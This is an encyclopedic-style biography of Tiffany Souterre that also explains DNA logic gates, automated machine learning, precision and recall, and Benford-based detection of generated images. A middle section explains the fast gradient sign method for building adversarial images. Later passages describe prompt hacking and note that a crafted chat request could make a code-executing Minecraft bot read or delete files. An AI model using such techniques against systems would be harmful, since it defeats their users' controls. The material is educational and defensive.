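# Tiffany Souterre: from genetic engineering to developer relations and Underscore_

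## From a doctorate in genetic engineering to data science (up to 2019)

Tiffany Souterre is a French specialist in machine learning, the building of programs that learn a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. She came to the field from biology, with a doctorate in genetic engineering, the deliberate alteration of an organism's DNA. Her undated GitHub profile lists her current job as senior developer advocate at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, after a post at Microsoft. Developer advocates teach outside programmers to use their company's tools and carry feedback back to the company, work known as developer relations, or DevRel. Souterre's work includes conference talks, tutorials, sample projects and a live-streamed show. She also speaks regularly on Underscore_, a French technology talk show.

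### Education and doctorate

The earliest trace of her studies is from the summer of 2012, when a student called Tiffany Souterre joined the first team from Évry, south of Paris, to enter iGEM, an international competition in which students engineer living organisms. The student is very probably the later developer advocate, because the name is rare and the field fits, though no source states this outright.

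In her entry on iGEM's *Team:Evry/Team* (2012), Souterre wrote that she had taken a BTS in biotechnology, a two-year French technical diploma, and was in her fifth year at Sup'Biotech, a biotechnology engineering school near Paris. The school, still young at the time, had 35 students in 2004 and has nearly 1,400 today (SupBiotech, 2026). She had spent six years learning to manipulate DNA and make bacteria take up foreign genes, but had only recently heard of synthetic biology, which treats genes as parts that an engineer can assemble into circuits. She hoped to learn enough "to work at the interface of biology and computer science".

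Most iGEM teams engineer bacteria, but the Évry team chose a frog, *Xenopus tropicalis*, because, as it explained in iGEM's *Project overview* (2012), it wanted to bring synthetic biology to animals with many kinds of tissue. Its members could inject DNA into a fertilised egg and test a design in under two weeks. They also worked towards a synthetic hormone system that used the plant hormone auxin to let one tissue signal to another without disturbing the frog's own hormones. They built a computer model of this system at the scale of a whole tadpole. According to iGEM's *Attributions* (2012), the work ran from mid-June to the end of September, part time for some members.

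Souterre's own contribution is hard to determine. The finished team page lists her in the laboratory group, while an unfinished version from iGEM (2012) lists her among the modellers. The finished page is better evidence, but she may have done some of both.

Souterre was still an engineering student in 2012 and had finished her PhD by the time of a 2019 conference biography, so she must have completed the doctorate between those dates. Her profile on DEV, a site for programmers, also gives the degree as a PhD in genetic engineering. No source found so far gives the thesis title, university, laboratory or year, or identifies papers from the doctorate.

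### Logic gates in DNA

Her GitHub profile lists a talk called "Comment programmer des portes logiques dans l'ADN" ("How to program logic gates in DNA"). No date, abstract or recording has turned up, nor anything linking the talk to her thesis. The subject is well documented, though, and one design makes the principle easy to follow.

A logic gate is a device whose output depends on its inputs by a fixed rule. An AND gate is on only if both of its inputs are on. Computer chips build logic gates from transistors, which control the flow of electric current. In a 2013 paper in *Science*, Jérôme Bonnet, Drew Endy and colleagues built logic gates inside the bacterium *E. coli* by controlling the flow of RNA polymerase, the enzyme that travels along DNA and copies a gene into RNA, the first step in making the gene's protein. The Centre de Biochimie Structurale's *Biologie Synthétique*, the web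 page of a Montpellier laboratory, describes the design. The enzyme starts at a stretch of DNA called a promoter and halts at a stop signal called a terminator. If a terminator sits between the promoter and the gene, the enzyme doesn't copy the gene.

The terminators in this design work in only one direction, so the polymerase runs straight through one that has been reversed. An enzyme called an integrase recognises a pair of short DNA sequences, one on each side of the terminator, and reverses the DNA between them. Each integrase recognises only its own pair.

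To make an AND gate, the designer puts two terminators in a row between the promoter and the gene. Integrase A can flip the first and integrase B can flip the second.

| Integrase A | Integrase B | First terminator | Second terminator | Does the cell read the gene? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | blocks | blocks | no |
| present | absent | flipped, open | blocks | no |
| absent | present | blocks | flipped, open | no |
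| present | present | flipped, open | flipped, open | yes |

In the experiments, one integrase appeared in response to the sugar arabinose and the other in response to a relative of the antibiotic tetracycline. The gene at the end of the line coded for a protein that glows green, so a glowing cell meant that both chemicals had reached it. The same two integrases can compute other rules if the designer rearranges the sites. If a single terminator sits inside both pairs of sites, for instance, either enzyme alone opens the path and the second flip closes it again, which makes an XOR gate, on when exactly one input is on.

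An integrase cannot undo its own flip, so the gate keeps a record of the inputs it has received. Guiziou, Mayonove and Bonnet (2019), in *Hierarchical composition of reliable recombinase logic devices*, call such gates single-use and asynchronous, meaning that the inputs need not arrive together. If a cell meets arabinose on Monday and the other chemical on Tuesday, it starts to glow on Tuesday, even if the arabinose is gone. An electronic AND gate would stay off in that case, because it needs both inputs at once. "Present" in the table therefore means "has been present at some point".

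That is an advantage for a medical test, because someone can read the result at the end. Bonnet and others used switches of this family in bacteria that detected glucose in urine from diabetic patients. To reset the switch, a designer can use a second protein that makes the integrase run backwards. The Centre de Biochimie Structurale describes a rewritable version that kept working for more than 100 cell divisions.

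Circuits with more inputs are harder to build. Four inputs can be on or off in 16 combinations, and a rule assigns an output to each, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible rules. Guiziou and colleagues showed that 14 standard devices are enough to build all of them if different strains of bacteria each do part of the calculation. Their devices cut the terminators out instead of flipping them. In their measurements, the two-input AND device was 58 times brighter when on than in its brightest "off" state, but the four-input one was only 37 times brighter. A cell is never completely dark in the "off" state, and a row of terminators probably stops the polymerase less well once some have been cut out.

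Researchers have since used integrases for purposes other than logic. Palmgren (2026), in *Retargeted Serine Integrases Enable Precise Large-Gene Insertion*, reports that Sangamo Therapeutics re-engineered Bxb1, one of the four integrases in the 2019 study, to insert long pieces of DNA at chosen places in the human genome. The insertion succeeded in up to 29% of T cells, a type of immune cell, from human donors.

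### The move into computing

Souterre has also given a talk about changing careers, "Les tribulations d'une jeune reconvertie en informatique" (roughly, "The trials of a young career-changer in computing"). Again, only the title is available, not the content of the talk.

The fullest account of the change is the short biography *Tiffany Souterre* (2019), on the speaker page of MiXiT, a French conference about ethics and diversity in technology. Souterre makes the move sound like less of a break than the title of her talk does. She wrote that after her PhD she kept looking for new patterns, now through data science and machine learning. She was working for an unnamed employer as a data scientist, someone who uses statistics and programming to draw conclusions from data. In her free time she tried out machine-learning algorithms, and she hoped one day to "leverage artificial intelligence and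 genetics to improve people's life". If the iGEM student of 2012 is the same person, she had wanted to combine the two fields for at least seven years.

She gave two talks at MiXiT that year. One, in French, showed how several people can write and debug code together remotely in VS Code, Microsoft's free code editor. The other, in English, was about how to fool a neural network.

### "Tensorflow, there is no spoon"

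A neural network is a machine-learning program made of layers of simple calculations, whose numerical weights are adjusted during training. TensorFlow is Google's free software library for building such networks. The rest of the title is a line from the film *The Matrix*, in which a boy explains that the spoon he appears to bend does not exist.

In *Tensorflow, there is no spoon*, Souterre discussed a flaw in the kind of neural networks used in self-driving cars, face recognition and security cameras. In her abstract, she offered to show the audience how to generate images that make a network see things that are not there, and then how to defend against them. Such an image is an adversarial example, an input to which someone has deliberately made slight changes so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Colyer (2017), in *When DNNs go wrong*, uses the term more broadly, for any input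 built to produce a wrong answer, and includes a 2015 paper by Nguyen and colleagues, "Deep neural networks are easily fooled".

One early demonstration became a standard teaching example. Lecture slides from Bar-Ilan University (2021) reproduce it, showing photographs that the image-recognition network AlexNet classified correctly next to altered copies, all of which it labelled "ostrich". Between them are pictures of the alterations, magnified ten times.

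The simplest example of how such a small change can matter so much is a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose a positive score means "ostrich" and a negative score means "not an ostrich". The image has 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker changes each pixel by 0.01, which is two or three levels on a screen with 256 levels of brightness, making it brighter where the weight is positive and darker where it is negative. Each change raises the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but all 10,000 together raise it by 1. A photograph of a bus that scored −0.5 now scores +0.5 and is classified as an ostrich.

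The attack's effect comes almost entirely from the direction of the changes. If the attacker brightened and darkened pixels by 0.01 at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.01 (the square root of 10,000, times 0.0001), a hundredth of what the deliberate attack achieves. This is why a classifier can cope well with a grainy photograph and still fail on an adversarial one. The number of pixels also matters, since the same attack on 100 pixels instead of 10,000 would move the score by only 0.01.

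A neural network is not linear, but for very small changes it behaves roughly as if it were, and the attacker can calculate the slope. Morris (2018), in *Breaking Neural Nets with Adversarial Examples*, explains the best-known recipe, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here x is the original image and J is the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is. The sign of each entry in the gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether brightening that pixel would make the answer more or less wrong. The method keeps only these signs, multiplies them by a small step ε (0.01 in the linear example), and adds the result to the image. Training a network already requires gradients of the loss with respect to the weights, so a library like TensorFlow has the code to compute gradients, and Morris needs only a short Python function for the whole attack. To make the network label the image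 as something in particular, such as an ostrich, the attacker computes the loss for that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which reduces the loss.

Many researchers were already studying adversarial examples by the time Souterre spoke about them. According to the abstract of a May 2018 keynote, *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, there had been an "explosion of research" over the previous few years, and the general problem had been central to information security for thousands of years.

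Her abstract does not name the defences she covered. One obvious defence, keeping the network's weights secret so that an attacker cannot use them to compute the gradient, works badly. USENIX's *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* explains that an image that fools one model often fools another, even a very different one. An attacker can therefore build the image against their own model and then try it on a remote system whose weights they have never seen. The same source mentions spam filters, malware filters and vehicles as possible targets.

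Adversarial training is a more direct defence. The developer generates attacked images while the network is learning and trains on those as well, with their correct labels. In the linear classifier, an attacker can move the score by at most ε times the total size of the weights, which in the example is 0.01 × 100 = 1. Training on attacked images reduces that total. If it falls from 100 to 20, the same attack moves the score by only 0.2, and the classifier still recognises the bus. An attacker can still move the score by 1 by changing each pixel by 0.05 instead of 0.01, but the larger change is easier to notice. Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs, because some of those thousands of tiny weights were picking up faint but real evidence about what was in the picture.

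## Developer relations at Microsoft and AWS

After the unnamed employer of 2019, the next company in Souterre's record is Microsoft. On GitHub, she writes that she "previously worked as a Data/ML engineer and Developer Relations at Microsoft", and on DEV she describes herself as "ex-Microsoft DevRel and Data/ML Engineer". Neither description makes clear whether the engineering job was also at Microsoft, and neither profile gives a start or end date for either job.

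Her talks don't help much with the dates. She was already presenting VS Code as a data scientist at MiXiT in 2019, so a talk about a Microsoft tool is weak evidence that Microsoft employed her at the time.

Souterre was working at AWS by 5 February 2024, when she and two colleagues opened the third season of its live-streamed show, *Build On Generative AI*, according to the episode list on the show's web page. She had probably joined some months earlier. In an undated post, AWS recommended a video series by "Tiffany", with no surname, about its coding assistant CodeWhisperer, and mentioned that the show's last season had covered more than 20 topics. Two seasons were about that long, one ending in June 2023 and the other in August 2024. Amazon had dropped the CodeWhisperer name by August 2024, so the post most likely dates from the second half of 2023.

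Both of her profiles list a senior role in developer relations for AI and machine learning at AWS, but neither is dated. Her newest dated article is from 1 November 2024, and no article, talk or repository of hers from 2025 or 2026 has turned up. She may well still have the job in late 2026, but this is unconfirmed.

### Courses, templates and talks

The largest Microsoft project on her GitHub profile is Data Science for Beginners, a free curriculum she describes as a Microsoft initiative to make the subject accessible to everyone. She contributed to the chapter on data science in the cloud, where people store data and train models on rented remote computers. Renting is often cheaper than buying because training may require a powerful machine for a few hours and then not again for weeks.

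She also lists a website template for Microsoft Tech Groups. Community organisers can use it to set up an event or conference site quickly, and she invites other programmers to improve it. She lists two other projects without naming an employer. DevConGalaxy is a library of workshops written by a community of developers, and a 2022 hackathon project helped the NGO Uni4Coop with its carbon footprint.

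One talk is titled "Y a-t-il un copilot dans mon IDE?" ("Is there a copilot in my IDE?"), a play on the French title of the film *Airplane!*. An IDE is the program in which a developer writes code, and GitHub Copilot is an assistant that suggests the next lines based on the existing code and comments. The talk dates from June 2021 at the earliest, when GitHub, which Microsoft owns, announced Copilot.

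Another talk covers GitHub Codespaces and GitHub Actions, which she calls the perfect development environment. Codespaces gives each programmer a workspace on a remote machine, built from a configuration file stored with the project. A newcomer can start in a browser without spending a day installing the right software versions. Actions runs chosen tasks, such as tests, whenever someone changes the code.

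### Automated machine learning

Souterre made a two-part video about automated machine learning on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. She also gave a talk in French on training, deploying and using a model "en quelques clics" ("in a few clicks").

Building a model by hand involves a lot of trial and error, and automated machine learning hands most of it to software. Suppose a telephone company wants to predict which customers will leave. The process goes roughly like this:

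1. The user uploads a table with one row per past customer and picks the column to predict, here whether the customer left. The user also chooses a measure of success and a time limit.
2. The software sets some rows aside for testing.
3. It prepares the other rows, filling gaps and turning entries such as "monthly contract" into numbers.
4. It trains a batch of candidate models, each of which combines a learning algorithm with particular settings.
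5. It scores each candidate on the rows it set aside, and uses the scores to decide what to try next.
6. When time runs out, it ranks the candidates. It may also combine several good ones into a single model.

The first part of Souterre's video is about building the model, and the second is about deploying and consuming it. Deploying a model means putting it on a server with a web address. Another program can then "consume" it by sending a customer's details to that address and getting a prediction back.

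The winning model's score usually overstates its accuracy a little. Suppose the software tests 100 models on the same 200 customers, and every model is really 80% accurate. By luck alone, their scores will typically vary by about 3 percentage points either way. If their errors were independent, the best model would score about 87%. Real models tend to make similar mistakes, which shrinks the effect, but the user still needs to test the winner on customers who weren't used to choose it.

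Automation also can't check whether the table makes sense. If one column holds the date of each customer's final bill, only customers who left will have an entry in it. The software will produce a model that looks nearly perfect but is useless for customers who haven't left yet.

### Precision and recall

In step 1 the user has to choose a measure of success. Another item on her list, "Recall ou precision : Quel modèle choisir ?" ("Recall or precision: which model to choose?"), covers that choice.

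Suppose a set of 1,000 items contains 50 positives, the items a model is meant to find. The model flags 60 items, and 40 of them are positive. Precision is the share of flagged items that are positive, 40 out of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of positive items that the model flagged, 40 out of 50, or 80%.

Plain accuracy is misleading here because a model that never flags anything would still be 95% accurate. This model is 97% accurate, with 20 false alarms and 10 misses.

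Most models give each item a score and flag those above a threshold, so a developer can trade one measure for the other by moving the threshold. With invented but plausible figures for a stricter and a looser threshold, the same model might do this:

| Threshold | Flagged | Correct | False alarms | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| strict | 30 | 28 | 2 | 22 | 93% | 56% |
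| middle | 60 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 67% | 80% |
| loose | 150 | 48 | 102 | 2 | 32% | 96% |

The choice depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Moving from strict to middle avoids 12 misses but adds 18 false alarms, so it makes sense if a miss is more than one and a half times as bad. Moving from middle to loose avoids 8 more misses but adds 82 false alarms, so it makes sense only if a miss is more than ten times as bad.

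In cancer screening a missed tumour is far worse than an unnecessary second scan, so recall matters more. A spam filter needs precision, because a junk message in the inbox is a small nuisance but a job offer in the spam folder may be a disaster.

Precision also depends on how common the positives are. Suppose only 5 of the 1,000 items are positive and the model is otherwise unchanged. It still catches 4 of them (80%), but it also raises about 21 false alarms, so precision drops to 16%. A model that did well on a balanced test set can therefore have much lower precision when positives are rare.

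### Benford's law and generated images

Souterre has given a talk on one approach to detecting fake images, "Benford's law to detect GAN-generated images". A GAN, or generative adversarial network, consists of two neural networks trained against each other. One generates images, and the other classifies images as real or generated.

Benford's law describes the first digits of numbers in many natural collections, such as populations or river lengths. One might expect each digit from 1 to 9 to come first equally often, but the share of numbers that start with digit d is close to

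P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

This gives 30.1% for 1, 17.6% for 2, and only 4.6% for 9. Steady growth shows why. A town of 1,000 people has to double before its population starts with a 2, but a town of 9,000 needs to grow by only 11% to reach 10,000. A town that grows at a constant rate therefore spends far longer with a leading 1 than with a leading 9. The law works best for numbers that range over several orders of magnitude.

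Pixel values usually run only from 0 to 255, which is too narrow a range for Benford's law, so detectors transform the image first. They can cut it into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describe each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, as the JPEG format does. The strengths of those patterns vary widely, and in ordinary photographs their first digits come close to Benford's law or a slightly adjusted version of it. The detector counts how often each digit comes first and measures how far the counts are from the expected frequencies. A GAN can produce a convincing face and still get these statistics wrong, which makes the distance large.

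The method does not seem to work well on newer generators. Many of these are diffusion models rather than GANs. They start from random noise and remove it step by step, so they may not leave the same traces. *Are Benford's Law-Based Detectors Effective for GAI Generated Images?*, a December 2024 conference paper, tested images that a generative AI system had made from four types of prompt: original, artificial, cartoon-like and realistic. Only about 60% of the "artificial" images broke Benford's law, and some that looked very artificial passed. It is unclear whether "artificial" here means one of the four types or all the generated images, but the detector performs poorly if it misses about 40% of either.

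The 60% figure is the detector's recall, but a user also needs to know its precision. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images are generated, the detector catches 30 of them, and one in ten real photographs also doesn't follow the law (an invented figure). The detector then raises 95 false alarms, so its precision is 24%.

The test is also two years old. There are no known results for the image generators of 2026, but there is little reason to expect the detector to do better on them. A developer who wanted to evade it would only have to match nine digit frequencies, which is easier than making the picture look real.

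### Build On Generative AI

At AWS, Souterre moved from conference talks to *Build On Generative AI*, a weekly live-streamed Twitch show about models that produce text, images or code. AWS lists her, based in Paris, as co-host with Mike Chambers in Brisbane. The show was running by January 2023.

The third season ran for 25 episodes, from 5 February to 22 August 2024. Sixteen featured guests, who often showed something they had built. In the other nine, Souterre appeared with Chambers, their colleague Darko Mesaros, or both. According to her notes on the first episode, *Generative AI on AWS* (2024), the three looked back at the beginnings of generative AI and tried to predict what 2024 would bring. She also demonstrated CodeWhisperer completing commands in a terminal, the text window where programmers type instructions to a computer.

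Most episodes taught a technique or an AWS product. One explained retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. Another covered tokenizers, which split text into the pieces that a model processes. On 7 June the three hosts discussed prompt hacking, which means writing inputs that make a model ignore its instructions. Prompt hacking is closely related to the adversarial images in her 2019 talk, but the attacker needs only words, not gradients.

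Games came up several times. In June a guest, Banjo Obayomi, presented a bot for the card game Slay the Spire. Souterre (2024) introduced the bot in *Build an LLM Bot to Conquer Slay the Spire* as an AI that plays on its own. Her own game project was in Minecraft, where players dig up and place the cubic blocks that make up the world.

### The Minecraft bot

On her GitHub profile, Souterre describes a Minecraft bot controlled by Amazon Bedrock and by Codex, "an AI created by OpenAI". Bedrock is an AWS service that gives programmers access to models from several companies through one interface. The original Codex was a model that turned plain English into code. OpenAI closed general access to it in March 2023, shortly before Amazon announced Bedrock, so Codex probably ran an earlier version of the bot and Bedrock a later one. In her 2024 articles about the bot, Souterre mentions only Bedrock.

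How her Codex version worked is not on record, but another programmer published a bot of the same kind. In the code by Chegham (2021), a player types a request such as "Come to me" into the game's chat. The program turns it into a comment, a line of notes in a computer program, and adds it below a list of examples, each a comment followed by the code that carries it out. Codex continues the pattern and writes the code for the new comment. For "Come to me", one set of examples already has the answer:

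`goToPlayer(bot, 2, target);`

The program runs whatever code comes back, and the bot walks to the player. "Mine 10 blocks of dirt" works the same way, except that the code sends the bot to look for dirt up to 128 blocks away. If the new code is well formed, the program adds it to the examples so that later requests can build on it.

Souterre's show notes *Play Minecraft with an AI!* (4 March 2024) describe the simpler first version of her Bedrock bot. She connected Claude, Anthropic's language model, to a bot made with Mineflayer, a free library for controlling Minecraft characters. A chat message went to Claude through Bedrock, and the reply came back into the game. With some changes to the prompt, the bot could act on a message as well as answer it.

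By the end of May the show was using an agent, a model that chooses actions to complete a task. Her notes *Agents on Amazon Bedrock* (2024) describe Chambers getting the bot to build a birthday cake out of blocks. The model chose which functions to use and in what order.

She explained the method in *Building an AI-Powered Minecraft Bot with Amazon Bedrock* (1 November 2024). The bot, Rocky, has a fixed set of functions written by a programmer, such as `action_dig`, each with a description in ordinary language. When a player types "dig a 2 by 2 hole", the program sends the request to the agent on Bedrock. The model reads it together with general instructions and the descriptions, and picks the function that fits. The program runs that function, and Mineflayer makes the bot dig. To give Rocky a new ability, a programmer writes and describes another function.

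Rocky was not Souterre's project alone, as Bingham (2024) also presented the bot at a conference, in *Claude plays Minecraft*, and described an earlier version that used a model from the company Cohere. The project's public code dates from 29 May 2024 and last changed on 1 April 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, though it's unclear who made that change. In an undated AWS video, a presenter called Tiffany, almost certainly Souterre, plays hide and seek with a bot that runs on Claude 3 Haiku, a small, fast model.

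The Codex approach is more flexible because the model can write code for requests that nobody planned for, but it is also much riskier. Chegham put a warning above the line that runs the generated code: "this is a very dangerous way to execute code!" A player's cleverly worded request might make the program read or delete files on the computer it runs on. Rocky can only use the functions it has, so a bad request is more likely to damage something in the game, such as a player's house. That limit matters because the project's server is open to the public and does not check usernames. Souterre warned readers who wanted to put the game online that anyone could join under another player's name.

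## Explaining technology on Underscore_ (from 2021)

Souterre has probably reached more people through Underscore_ than through her conference talks and AWS streams combined. Michaël de Marliave, a YouTuber known as Micode, publishes the French-language talk show as a podcast and on YouTube. He started his main channel, also called Micode, about nine years ago to explain computing to the general public. According to Hembert's *Micode / MiCorp* (2026), that channel had 1.98 million subscribers by September 2026, and he had moved into documentaries, with one planned for cinemas by 2027.

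### The show and its audience

The first episode of Underscore_ came out on 24 February 2021. Pod Engine's *Underscore_*, a page on a podcast analytics site, shows 548 episodes up to 16 November 2026, or nearly two a week, although the total appears to include repeats. The show had 122.5 million YouTube views by 3 July 2025. Its podcast version has an average rating of 4.9 out of 5 from 4,091 ratings, nearly all of them on Spotify, but people who rate a podcast tend to like it already.

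The podcast directory PodcastAI describes Underscore_ as a talk show about computing, with topics ranging from entrepreneurship and hacking to software development and AI. De Marliave usually presents, with one or two regulars and often a guest. One episode from February 2025 lasts 142 minutes, while some of the shorter ones cover a single subject in 14 minutes.

In an episode from early 2026, the entrepreneur Jean-Louis Quéguiner discussed whether the big AI companies had trained their models on YouTube videos without permission. One clue, according to the notes on Apple Podcasts, is that models produce made-up subtitles. If a speech-recognition model was trained on videos whose subtitles often end with a translator's credit after the talking has stopped, it may produce a similar credit when given a silent recording. The notes credit de Marliave, his colleague Matthieu Lambda and Quéguiner,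 but not Souterre.

On 28 February 2025 the show released a 45-minute special in which President Emmanuel Macron answered questions about whether France was ready for AI. His appearance is a good sign of the show's standing, but it is not evidence about Souterre, whom the listing does not mention.

### Host or panellist?

Souterre calls herself a "recurring speaker" on her GitHub profile and a "speaker on the Underscore_ talk show with Micode" on DEV. Pod Engine, however, lists her as one of three hosts, with de Marliave and Lambda.

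The show's own credits are closer to her description, and "regular panellist" is a safer term for Souterre than "host". The Apple Podcasts notes for an episode of 14 November 2022 list de Marliave as *animateur*, or presenter, and Souterre as *chroniqueuse*, which on a French talk show means a regular panellist, often with segments of their own. Lambda has the same title in other episodes, so Pod Engine has probably grouped the presenter and the regulars under "host". Its page also seems to be partly automated, since the summary of the newest episode still contains the placeholder "[Host Name]".

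It is unclear when or how she joined. The November 2022 episode is her earliest dated appearance found so far, but the show was already 21 months old by then and she may well have appeared earlier. The notes for that episode contain the same advertisement as notes from 2026, so someone edited them later. The title they give her may therefore reflect a later role, though there is no particular reason to doubt that she took part in the episode.

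Her most recent credit is on an episode that the show repeated on 30 April 2026. She was on the panel for Lambda's segment, in which he used a trip to South Korea to explain why Google Maps, Google Translate and Apple's AirTags are less important there than in France. According to Apple Podcasts, he described local alternatives such as Naver Maps and the translation app Papago, and the history, economics and regulation that helped South Korean companies grow.

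The notes don't give that episode's original date, so the repeat doesn't show that she was still recording in 2026. Pod Engine still listed her in November 2026, which is weak evidence that she was. She certainly isn't in every episode, but too few credits are available to work out how often she appears.

The notes reveal even less about Souterre's opinions. They list the people on set and summarise the discussion, but don't attribute any particular claim about AI's risks, limits or benefits to her. Quéguiner's criticism of AI companies, for example, isn't evidence of what Souterre thinks.

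### Simulating natural selection

The November 2022 episode is the best-documented example of her work on the show. Souterre joined de Marliave and David Louapre, a physicist who runs the French YouTube channel Science Étonnante, to test an evolution simulator live, a subject that suited a biologist turned programmer. She probably still worked at Microsoft then, since the earliest evidence of her working at AWS dates from 2023.

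The simulator is a web app by MinuteLabs, inspired by Primer, a YouTube channel that explains ideas with populations of simple animated creatures. The panel discussed behaviour that can seem counterintuitive, how useful the app was for teaching, and what such models leave out. The notes don't record who made which point.

In Primer's version, creatures start each simulated day at the edge of a field with a fixed supply of energy and look for food. A creature that finds nothing, or runs out of energy before getting back to the edge, dies. One piece of food is enough to survive. A creature that finds two also has one offspring, which inherits its speed, size and range of vision with small random changes. If fast creatures leave more offspring, the next generation is faster on average, without anyone programming the creatures to improve.

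Each advantage has a price:

energy used per second = size³ × speed² + range of vision

Leaving aside the energy used for vision, doubling the speed of a creature of size 1 with 100 units of energy makes it use energy four times as fast. It can then move for only a quarter as long, so it covers half the distance.

| Speed | Energy per second | Seconds of movement | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
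| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 44 | 67 |
| 2 | 4 | 25 | 50 |

Whether speed is worth it depends on how much competition there is for food. With ten creatures and 50 pieces of food, a slow creature has plenty of time and can search twice as much ground as one moving at speed 2. When there are many creatures, the slow one often arrives too late. If both are 20 units from the same piece of food, the fast creature reaches it in 10 seconds with enough energy left to go home, and the food is gone by the time the slow one arrives at 20 seconds.

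So slow creatures can do well at first and multiply until crowding lets fast ones beat them. Evolution isn't heading for one best speed, because the best speed depends on how many other creatures there are and how fast they move.

Faster creatures also don't make a larger population. A creature that eats one piece of food survives to the next day, and a creature that eats two also leaves one offspring. The next day's population therefore can't exceed the 50 pieces of food, however fast the creatures become. It may even shrink, since fast creatures have a shorter range and might leave distant food uneaten. Natural selection favours creatures that do better than their neighbours, even when the population as a whole does worse.

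Size works in a similar way. A creature that is 20% larger uses about 73% more energy to move at the same speed, because energy use rises with the cube of size (1.2³ ≈ 1.73). In Primer's version, it can also eat creatures sufficiently smaller than itself, which can help while there are plenty of them. Once they are gone, the extra size is mostly a disadvantage.

These results depend heavily on the formula. Suppose the energy used per second rose in proportion to speed instead of speed squared. A creature at speed 2 would then use 2 units a second, move for 50 seconds and cover 100 units, as far as the slow one. Being slow would no longer have any advantage in this example. The simulator is good for showing how selection follows from inheritance, variation and unequal survival, but a biologist can't use it to predict whether a real species will get faster. That would require measuring the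 benefits and drawbacks of speed for the real animal.

A single run can also mislead by chance. If a creature has a 25% chance of finding no food on a given day, a new mutation that reduces this to 20% will still disappear on its first day 20% of the time. A teacher who runs the simulation once might conclude that the mutation was harmful. Running it 20 times with the same settings would give a much better idea of its effect.

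### The Underscode livestreams

Souterre's GitHub profile also lists two undated "Live Underscode" livestreams, "AI in Minecraft" and "Discussion around NLP". Underscode was very probably a live programming offshoot of the show, since its name combines Underscore and "code".

The Minecraft stream probably featured the bot she later worked on at AWS, or an earlier version of it. Her employer at the time depends on the version shown. If it was the Codex version, she was most likely at Microsoft, while a stream about the Bedrock version could not have taken place before April 2023.

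Natural language processing (NLP) is the use of computers to work with ordinary human language. A bot that takes requests from players needs it because the same word can mean different things. In French, for example, *pioche* can mean the pickaxe a Minecraft player digs with or the pile card players draw from.

Modern language models handle this by turning each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers and then adjusting the list according to the words around it. A toy version needs only two numbers, one for "tool" and one for "cards". Let *pioche* start at (0.5, 0.5), halfway between its two meanings. Let *creuser*, "to dig", be (0.9, 0) and *cartes*, "cards", be (0, 0.9). If the model averages *pioche* with the most relevant word nearby, it gets:

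| Nearby word | Tool | Cards | Likely meaning of *pioche* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *creuser* | 0.7 | 0.25 | pickaxe |
| *cartes* | 0.25 | 0.7 | draw pile |

A real model uses hundreds or thousands of numbers for each word, and they don't have neat labels like "tool". It also learns to determine which nearby words are relevant and how much weight to give each one, in a step called attention. The model repeats this step over many layers, so each word's numbers can reflect information from a whole sentence or a much longer text. During training, the model typically predicts the next word repeatedly, and the training process adjusts its numbers to improve the predictions.

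The toy model also shows one way this can go wrong. Suppose the training text was mostly about Minecraft, so that *pioche* starts at (0.8, 0.2). *Cartes* is still a strong enough clue, as the average is (0.4, 0.55). But a weaker clue of (0, 0.5) gives (0.4, 0.35), and the model wrongly interprets *pioche* as a pickaxe in a sentence about cards. More context would often fix the mistake. A bot that gets only a few words in a chat window may not have more context, so it makes sense to have it ask the player what they meant.
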